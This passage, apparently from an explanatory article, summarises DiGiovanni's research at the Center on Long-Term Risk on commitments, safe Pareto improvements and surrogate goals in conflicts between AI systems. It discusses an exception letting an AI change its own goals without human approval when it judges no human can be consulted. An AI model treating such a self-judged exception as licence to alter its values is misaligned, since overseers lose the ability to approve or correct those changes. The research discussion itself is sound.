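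Early commitments could also rule out an improvement before anybody has considered it. A side that has rushed to commit to fighting after any refusal can't later agree to a lottery. DiGiovanni also worries about rules that people adopt for other reasons. Suppose developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could approve a change. The system could not adopt a surrogate goal to make later conflicts less destructive. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult a human, and thinks this would add very little risk. But the system would have to judge for itself whether it could still consult anyone.

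DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't certain enough to rely on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without first considering safer alternatives. It also wants to find out whether both sides would still favor safe Pareto improvements when one side commits first. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument still holds in that case, but DiGiovanni wants to check it more carefully because committing first changes each side's incentives.
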